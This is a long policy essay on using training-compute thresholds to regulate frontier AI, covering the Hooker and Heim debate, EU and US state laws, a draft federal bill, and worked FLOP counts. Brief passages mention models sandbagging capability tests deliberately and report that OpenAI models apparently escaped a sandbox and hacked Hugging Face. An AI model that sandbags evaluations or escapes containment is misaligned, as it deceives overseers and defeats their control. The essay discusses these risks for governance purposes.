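She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute. Scaling laws reliably predict loss, but performance on tasks is more erratic. Code generation has improved fairly predictably with scale, but other abilities have not. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than a hundred models because each data point requires another training run, and a legislature would need predictions well beyond the range tested.

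Her remaining complaints are about what training compute doesn't measure. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. Models that serve many languages need more compute to reach the same quality in each language, so a single threshold penalises them. A product may also combine several models with search and other tools into a system that can do more than any of its parts.

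The leaderboard and the comparison with BLOOM are weaker evidence than they look, because they rank models by parameters, and no one in this dispute defends a parameter threshold. Another of Hooker's examples still holds when models are ranked by compute. Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, although Falcon had used around five times as much compute, going by the token counts their developers published (about 15 trillion for Llama and 3.5 trillion for Falcon). But both models are below 10^25 FLOP, and a first filter can rank mid-range models incorrectly as long as the dangerous ones are above the threshold.

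This is essentially Heim and Koessler's reply. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, citing Hooker, but say she overlooks what the threshold is for. If it only decides which models get a closer look, the tests that follow will show the difference safety training makes. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, adds that the most capable language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, whatever the pattern among less capable models. It also points out that if a law dropped the threshold and relied on tests alone, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands that obviously pose no such danger. Large companies could afford that more easily than startups.

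Hooker proposes scoring each model on an index that combines compute with tests relevant to the feared risks, then auditing the top 5% or 10% of each year's models. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of the median income and so rises with it. She argues that fixed limits suit measures like birth weight because their distributions hardly change from year to year.

This would give regulators a steady workload and keep the threshold from becoming obsolete. However, a developer could not know before training whether its model would be in the top tenth, because that depends on test results and on what its competitors release, so the regulator would lose the early notice that makes duties at the training stage worthwhile. A relative rule can also pick the wrong models. It covers the top tenth even in a year when none of them is dangerous, and it drops a dangerous model once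 enough others outscore it. Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds is more persuasive than the proposed replacement.

### What later models showed

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It performs better when it uses more computing power on a question, and none of that inference compute is counted in the training total. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider it almost certain that o1-mini was below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

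These releases support Hooker's argument. Heim and Koessler had written only weeks earlier that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others with far more compute. The mini models seem to have come close to doing that in mathematics and coding, though OpenAI has not published the compute figures needed to confirm it. Heim and Koessler had also recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. But by mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10% to 20% of a model's training compute.

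Caputo (2025) went further in a working draft, describing growing evidence that progress through ever larger pre-training runs was ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats falling compute needs as the most widely discussed structural threat to such rules, and repeats Hooker's point about inference.

But the later evidence doesn't all favour her. Ball and Ramakrishnan, critics of compute thresholds, expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold legislators set today. If so, the threshold will still cover the strongest models and will mostly miss smaller ones that are very good at particular things. Missing a model that is very good at breaking into computers is a serious failure, but less so if the same company has also trained a model above the threshold, because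 the regulator then at least knows whom to ask.

Transformer suggests fixing the compute measure by including the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for inference. Including reinforcement learning is sensible because the developer plans and controls it. Inference is harder to include because nobody knows before release how many people will use a model or how long they will let it work on each question.

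A more ambitious fix is effective compute, which adjusts the total for better methods. Suppose that new techniques let a developer match GPT-4's loss with a quarter of the compute GPT-4 needed. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as 2 × 10^25. Someone has to choose the performance measure used for this adjustment, and nobody can apply it until the model exists. If the measure is loss, effective compute is as indirect a guide to real danger as training compute is. If it is a set of tests, a company can game the figure by gaming the tests. Verifying the figure may also require access to trade secrets. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use effective compute internally, for example to decide when to pause for safety tests, and that regulators not use it for now.

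### Capability tests

Instead of relying on proxies, governments could regulate models that can do dangerous things. The United States government has moved in this direction for cybersecurity with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, which contains no compute figure, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

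The arrangement is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two can jointly choose which partners get early access. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence or permit.

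Classified tests are hard to game because a developer cannot easily train a model to do well or badly on questions it has never seen. But the developer also cannot tell in advance whether its next model will be covered, and outsiders cannot check the decision. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that does not want its model designated can choose not to ask for designation.

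A compulsory version would still have to deal with several weaknesses of testing that Heim and Koessler list. Testers can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, since a better prompt might bring it out. Small changes in wording can change the results a great deal. Researchers disagree about which tests are adequate, so a company can choose the ones that suit it. A company could also make its model do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a deceptive model might do the same without anyone's instruction.

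Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if a law applies only once somebody finds a dangerous ability, a developer is better off not looking for it, or at least not writing it down. This would be particularly damaging because the public depends on these companies for much of what it knows about the risks. The incentive is strongest when the test result decides whether the law applies. If a compute threshold already requires the company to run the tests, the company can't avoid the law by staying ignorant, although it can still test half-heartedly.

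Some people still want legislation to use a capability standard. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a definition based on the relevant capabilities and keep it up to date. The think tank cites the EU's AI Act, which defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models instead of by a fixed figure. That definition is flexible, but a company planning a training run cannot tell from it whether the law will apply. The EU makes it usable by presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

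### Company spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate the company instead of the model. Ball, a policy analyst, wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. The duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including research, security and internal use of models.

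They compare this with two older kinds of regulation. American drug law regulates individual products, which makes sense because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Financial regulation often covers whole companies, because products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. They argue that frontier AI is much more like banking.

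The strongest part of the case for regulating companies rather than models is that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might combine a powerful model trained without information about dangerous pathogens with a weak one trained on it. Or it might use a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then train a successor that falls below the compute threshold. If the rule applied to models, a court would have to decide whether the successor is covered because the earlier model was, a question that doesn't arise if the rule applies to the company.

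Regulating by company also avoids the need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust their models, so requiring a report for every adjustment would be absurd, and requiring one only for major releases would lead to arguments about which releases are major. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that the company report at regular intervals on any important new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and separately before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

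Spending does fairly well on Heim and Koessler's criteria. A company knows its budget before it trains anything, and accountants can verify what it spent. A spending threshold also exempts small firms by design. But spending is a poor guide to what any particular model can do, since a company might spend several billion dollars on mediocre models. Transformer claims that spending is less closely related to performance than compute is, though it gives no figures.

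A threshold of $1 billion would also be much higher than the existing ones. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a 10^26 run costs $70 million, so $1 billion would pay for about fourteen runs. Salaries and failed experiments add a lot to the cost, but a lean company could plausibly train a model above California's compute threshold every year and stay below the spending threshold. The gap between the two thresholds widens as training gets cheaper. A legislature could choose a lower figure, but it would then cover more firms that do nothing dangerous.

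The spending test also relies on difficult definitions. In the sample text, research counts if its "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with abilities comparable to typical human cognition, and a company's lawyers could argue at length about whether its research meets that description. Companies might also divide the spending among subsidiaries, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, partly because there are so few firms to watch.

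Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If models well behind the frontier became capable of serious harm, many smaller companies could build them, and a rule for the biggest spenders would miss those companies. They say they have no very good answer to this. They argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, which is probably true but leaves the smaller companies uncovered.

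### Combining the measures

Joining two measures with "and" narrows a law, while joining them with "or" widens it. SB 1047's drafters worried that 10^26 FLOP would become cheap, so they also required the compute for a model to cost more than $100 million. Transformer notes that versions of the bill also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. It calls this clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it because a vague clause may be better than a loophole.

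Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, provided its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include parameters, the amount and quality of the data, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes a large reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Measures that are too slow or too easy to game for a first filter can be useful here because an official weighs them together for each model, but somebody has to notice the model first.

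SB 53 combines compute with company size by placing its heavier duties only on frontier developers with large revenues. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such hybrids a sensible intermediate step towards a rule based on the company alone. A hybrid can cover security and internal governance at a company that trains one very large model and several small ones, but it covers the small models only if the law explicitly includes them. If the duties apply only to models above the threshold, a successor to o1-mini remains exempt even though its developer is well known to the state.

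Heim and Koessler propose that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more easily reversed the duties based on it should be. A compute threshold can therefore justify requiring notices, tests and protection of the weights, but not banning a model's release. To ban a release, the regulator needs test results and ideally an estimate of the actual risk, which depends on who might use the model and how well society could cope. Duties to vet staff or protect training methods are best tied to the company, since they have no natural connection to any one model.

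Under this plan, compute comes first because it is the only measure strongly related to capability that both the developer and the regulator can know before training starts. A compute threshold will miss some small but capable models, so the regulator needs a power to designate them. It will also catch harmless models, so developers need a way to have those exempted. The need for exemptions will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which supports compute as a first filter, forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Examining all of them closely could overwhelm a small agency. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, warns that this kind of work could also draw safety staff away from harms that are already happening.

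The hardest case for any combination of measures is a small company that builds on another firm's open-weight model. Neither its training compute nor its spending would bring it under the law. The law would cover it only if a regulator designated it, and before release the regulator would probably learn about the model only from an employee or a cloud company.

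## Setting the number: what current laws chose and which models they miss

A legislature that uses training compute as its first filter has to choose a threshold. Europe's main threshold is one-tenth of the one in American state laws, and neither comes from a measurement of danger. In late 2026, a proposal to write the European figure into federal law started a public argument.

### The cost of each mistake

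A number that is too low burdens the developers of harmless models, and one that is too high lets dangerous models go unexamined. Some simple arithmetic helps to compare the two mistakes. Suppose a legislature is thinking of lowering its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. The change is worthwhile if, for the average model between the two lines:

p × H > c

Here c is the cost of the duties for one model, H is the harm done by a catastrophe, and p is the chance that the duties prevent one. SB 53 counts a billion dollars of damage as catastrophic. If H is a billion dollars and c is $1 million, the lower threshold is worth its cost if the duties prevent a catastrophe for more than one model in a thousand. If the only duty is a short notice that costs $10,000 to prepare, the required rate falls to one in a hundred thousand.

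These dollar figures are illustrations, and nobody has a good estimate of p. But the formula shows why it makes little sense to argue about the threshold without saying which duties come with it. It also shows why it would help to know which models fall between the thresholds. If they are mostly old chatbots that millions of people have used without disaster, p is tiny, but it could be much larger if they include some of this year's best models at hacking.

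An average also doesn't show how the burden differs by company size. A safety report takes roughly as much work at a company with twenty employees as at one with five thousand, so the same duty burdens the smaller company more.

### The thresholds in law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these together as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American and international rules and finds that they agree more on what developers must do than on which developers and models to cover. The table gives the thresholds as of December 2026.

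| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, from the Commission's guidelines | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force since August 2025 |
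| US Executive Order 14110, all models | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training, weight security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | The same reports | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
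| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Transparency, safety framework, incident reports | Enacted |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | Safety tests, published plans, outside evaluation, incident reports | Private draft |

The EU's two figures are less rigid than the American ones, because a provider can argue that its model is an exception. A California developer above 10^26 cannot, although its duties are lighter.

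The table omits the federal order of June 2026 because that order uses a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models it covers. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, says developers should expect to have to ask the government whether their models qualify. If the order used a published number instead, developers could check for themselves.

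### Where the numbers came from

The EU based its 10^25 threshold on the market at the time, so the heavier duties were meant to apply to existing products from the start. When negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, the European Commission said it would capture the most advanced models then available, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed a few weeks earlier, used a figure ten times higher, 10^26. No publicly known model had reached that level by then, so the threshold would affect the next generation of models, not current products. The order included no reason for the number, which would apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site with machine-written summaries, no model triggered the threshold before Trump revoked the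 order 15 months later.

The order's threshold of 10^26 stayed in use in state law after the order ended. California's SB 1047 combined it with a cost test of $100 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft also set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. After vetoing the bill, Governor Newsom turned to a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The legislature tried to put their recommendations into law with SB 53, which kept 10^26 but replaced the cost test with a revenue test for the heavier duties. New York and Illinois then adopted the same 10^26 threshold.

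Three states now use 10^26, a number that began as a placeholder in a 2023 federal order. Copying it is practical because a company has to do only one calculation for all three states. But nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that threshold, and the first legislature to use it had no more evidence for it than the White House did.

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because, according to its guidelines, that is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. This converts the parameter count in Recital 98 of the AI Act into FLOP. The threshold only separates general-purpose models from narrow ones.

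Executive Order 14110 used the same 10^23 for a completely different purpose. It applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. These models can be useful in their own field with much less compute than a chatbot needs, so a general threshold of 10^26 would miss all of them. Evo 2, a DNA model from February 2025, shows how large the gap is. Its developers reported 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, so:

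6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute was 22 times the order's biological threshold, but Trump had revoked the order a month earlier. It was about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a forty-fifth of California's, and California's SB 53 has no lower threshold for biological models. Evo 2 isn't necessarily dangerous, and its developers deliberately excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from its training data. But a law with a single high threshold doesn't require anyone to check whether the next developer of such a model excludes them too.

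### Which models are on each side

Few developers publish enough to place their models exactly, so the position of many well-known models is an estimate.

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is far below every threshold in the table. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla were each trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 operations. They would count as general-purpose models in the EU today but would not be presumed to carry systemic risk.

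Training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, based on the 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens its developer reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the model came close to American models seven to ten months older, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. Even the lower of the two disputed thresholds would therefore have missed a model less than a year behind the frontier.

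The best documented model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta said it trained with 3.8 × 10^25. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, put Mistral Large 2, from the French startup Mistral, at about the same level. Longterm Wiki gives 3 × 10^25 for GPT-5 but doesn't include enough detail to show where the figure came from.

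Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. That is above the 10^26 threshold and would make Grok 4 a frontier model under all three state laws.

Anthropic's models are harder to place because the company has mostly given costs rather than compute figures. In early 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet should not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to 24 Канал's *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів*, a Ukrainian news report. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $20 million to $50 million would buy between 3 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the model above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

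This conversion is rough. The same report gives about $100 million for GPT-4, which at the same price would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, seven times outside estimates of the compute used to train it. Part of the difference is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 earlier, when computing cost more. But companies may also include different things in a "training cost", so we can't use a dollar figure to determine whether a model is above a threshold.

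### A federal bill with the European number

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its draft of a federal AI safety bill. The draft would set the compute threshold at 10^25. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), another law firm's note, covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models.

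The evaluators would also have to tell the department if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The power to stop a model is much narrower than the duty to test one. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model was likely to soon cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill would leave the government unable to act against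 a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

The low compute threshold therefore comes with a high threshold for intervention. That fits the principle that a crude measure should lead only to duties the government can easily reverse. It also means that lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would mostly add testing and paperwork, because few models between the two thresholds would be at any risk of a ban.

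### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's former AI adviser, attacked the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that it was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP used to train today's leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also cover developers of much weaker ones. He said large companies could absorb the expense, while smaller firms and independent developers would fall further behind.

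Taken alone, the number supports him. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million, which a startup with ordinary venture funding can afford. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Mistral crossed that threshold in 2024, when it was about a year old. A law that required outside evaluation for every developer above 10^25 would burden companies much smaller than Anthropic.

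But the draft grew out of a framework, published in June, that also tests company size. According to Baker Botts, the framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. If the bill keeps that test, the small firms Sacks worries about are exempt however much compute they use, and the lower threshold would mainly add models from companies that are already large. His objection would become serious if Congress kept 10^25 but dropped the size test.

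SB 53 addresses the same worry by reserving its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. A developer that passes only the compute threshold has to publish a high-level transparency report, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Congress could combine this revenue test with the lower compute threshold, so that a startup at 10^25 would have to provide a page or two of information and a large company would have to undergo an outside evaluation.

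The comparison with 10^27 is weaker. No leading developer has published a total that would confirm it, and estimates for individual models vary widely. Even if it is correct, a law on dangerous models doesn't have to follow the frontier, because a model with a hundredth of the leader's compute may or may not be able to help somebody attack a power grid. Sacks would have a better argument if he could show that models between 10^25 and 10^26 had been harmless in use. People have used GPT-4 since 2023 without any known catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 describes, which is some support for this claim about older models. It is much weaker support for the claim about newer models, which get more capability from the same compute.

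Sacks made a broader accusation in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. In August 2026 he compared a proposal for a new testing body to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article sympathetic to Sacks, collects these remarks. The DMV comparison doesn't fit the October draft well, because a developer could release its model without waiting for approval unless Commerce won a court order.

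Regulatory capture is also a poor explanation for the number itself, because a threshold of 10^25 that exempts small companies puts costs on Anthropic and its largest rivals and gives smaller competitors an advantage. Other parts of the draft would help Anthropic more clearly, by overriding some state laws, including parts of California's, and preventing most federal agencies from suspending a model. CNA reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

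Supporters of stricter rules focused on those parts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the draft fell well short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had said should be a condition for overriding state law. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics that the text was an early translation of the company's framework into a bill, shared with a few congressional offices, and that Anthropic would revise the language on state powers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

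Both sides have money at stake. Sacks invests in technology companies, and investors in startups usually prefer rules with few fixed costs. Anthropic would be subject to whatever law results, and Mother Jones reports that it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its own models

In early December, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave a different reason for preferring the lower threshold. He said most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

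McCandlish is well placed to know, as a founder of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws behind the 6ND formula. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026), a profile of the founders written with the company's stock market listing in view, says he is responsible for preparing ever larger models. But he is defending his own company's bill, and he gave neither totals nor a method of counting.

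If he is right, the state laws cover less than they appear to. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer in California if it had ever started a training run above 10^26. But SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and a model below that threshold isn't one. Anthropic already publishes long reports on its models, so readers might notice no difference. But those reports would be voluntary, and a less forthcoming developer with similar models could publish nothing.

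McCandlish didn't say which models he meant by "most," so his statement doesn't show whether the threshold is working. AI companies usually sell a range of models, from a small, cheap one to a large flagship. If the models below 10^26 were the small ones, the threshold is working roughly as intended. If they included Anthropic's strongest models of the year, it is failing, because it misses some of the systems that prompted the law.

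Whether a model is covered could also depend on the counting method. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Suppose a model used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP in pre-training, and post-training made up 20% of its total compute, the top of the range that Ball and Ramakrishnan reported for 2025. The total would be (0.9 × 10^26) ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model would be covered. Someone who counted only pre-training would in good faith place it below the 10^26 threshold.

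When Anthropic told Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10^26, it added that its future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most of its new models were apparently still below 10^26. Perhaps better methods let the company improve its models without using ten times the compute, which would count against a 10^26 threshold. Or perhaps it put the extra compute into one or two flagships, which would be compatible with that threshold.

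His statement also doesn't directly contradict Sacks, because the largest model on the market could have used 10^27 FLOP even if most Claude models used less than a tenth of that. But his statement makes "leading models are at 10^27" a doubtful premise for setting the law, since a company that competes at the frontier says it has released many models well below that level.

At least one regulator, the European Commission, could check the claim, because the EU requires providers of general-purpose models to record the compute used in training and the Commission can ask to see the documentation. SB 53 contains no comparable duty to publish a total. Requiring every developer above 10^25 to report only its training compute would cost each one very little and would give legislators figures that their current debate lacks. By the earlier arithmetic, this requirement would need to prevent very few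 catastrophes to be worth its cost, so the case for setting the threshold at 10^25 is much stronger for notification than for compulsory outside evaluation.

### California's experience with 10^26

SB 53 was in force when the break-in at Hugging Face happened, but the state said the law did not require a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained the models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the law's threshold. OpenAI has not published the total training compute for GPT-5.6 Sol or for the unreleased prototype, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

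A simpler explanation doesn't depend on compute. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the law sets a high bar for harm and expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Under those terms, OpenAI would have had nothing to report even if the threshold had been 10^25 and both models had been far above it, so the incident is poor evidence about where to set the threshold.

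Pho's article also reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one. That bill, SB 1047, imposed stricter duties but used the same 10^26 threshold, plus a cost test. If the models were in fact below 10^26, it would have missed them too.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold. In November 2026, his administration returned to his earlier objection in its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The governor's summary describes proposed baseline standards for "all AI companies" and includes no new compute figure.

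Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include a two-person firm that fine-tunes a small model to sort invoices. The recommendations also call for independent testing, which would be absurd for such a firm because c in the formula would be large compared with its income and p would be close to zero. The legislature could apply a few cheap standards to everyone and require testing only from larger developers. The list of recommendations published by the news site CalMatters already suggests this division, because it asks only developers of "large AI systems" to demonstrate an emergency shutdown.

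Advice on how to make that division is starting to appear, though its sources are not always independent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the state office that receives incident reports, while one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. Whoever drafts the next bill will have to define "large", and unless they find a better measure, they will again use a number of FLOP.

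## Counting a model's training compute and declaring it

To know whether its model crosses a threshold, a developer has to calculate the model's total training compute, and two honest engineers can reach different totals for the same model. SB 53 leaves the method to the developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. A provider may use either one, or a method of its own, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

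Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good worked example because Meta published nearly all the figures needed for both methods.

### From the model's structure

One method counts the operations that the model's design requires for each token and multiplies them by the number of tokens. For an ordinary language model, this is the 6ND formula again. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes on the model, gives 15.6 trillion training tokens and adds that Meta deliberately avoided a mixture-of-experts design, so every parameter is active for every token:

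6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out attention, which takes more compute on long passages. Meta mostly used passages of about 8,000 tokens, but around 5% of the training used passages of 131,000. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 operations. Nvidia's instructions for testing its chips on this model support that figure. They give 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one training passage, which is 8,192 tokens long in their example. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, that comes to 4.1 × 10^25.

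### From the chips

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the 405B model, a figure that already combines the number of chips with the time. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. During the main part of pre-training the chips achieved about 40% of that, so:

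(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

An auditor could easily use the wrong peak speed here. The H100 is twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so using that speed by mistake would give 8.8 × 10^25.

The share of peak speed is harder to determine. According to Erben and colleagues, it is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. An outsider who knew Meta's chip-hours but had to guess the share could estimate the total at anywhere from 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would give 5.5 × 10^25 for Llama. The method is therefore accurate only if the developer measures and discloses the share.

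### Why the results differ, and how much error is acceptable

The hardware count for Llama is about 16% higher than the 6ND count. Attention explains nearly half of that gap. Most of the rest could come from the 40% figure, which applies to the main part of pre-training, while the chip-hours may include slower phases too. If the average over all those hours was 37%, which only Meta can check, the hardware count would be 4.06 × 10^25, the same as the detailed count.

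Equipment failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced the achieved speed by only about 1%. They estimate that fine-tuning added about 1% to the compute.

None of this affects Llama's legal position, because even the lowest count is almost four times the EU threshold and the highest is less than half of California's. The error matters only close to a threshold. With a 30% margin, a model with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the EU threshold.

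A regulator can accept that much uncertainty about risk, since 30% more compute makes a model hardly more capable. Letting the provider choose the method is a bigger problem. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A provider that got 8 × 10^24 by one method and 1.3 × 10^25 by the other would be tempted to report the lower figure.

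They recommend that providers report both counts and that the regulator use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which in this example is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The Commission did not adopt the idea. Requiring both counts from every provider may be excessive, but the Commission could reasonably ask for them from any provider whose total falls in the uncertain range.

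### Why only active parameters count

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If all 671 billion parameters were counted, the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU threshold. The correct figure is a third of the threshold, because the law counts operations and the chips do no arithmetic for the parts of the network that a token skips.

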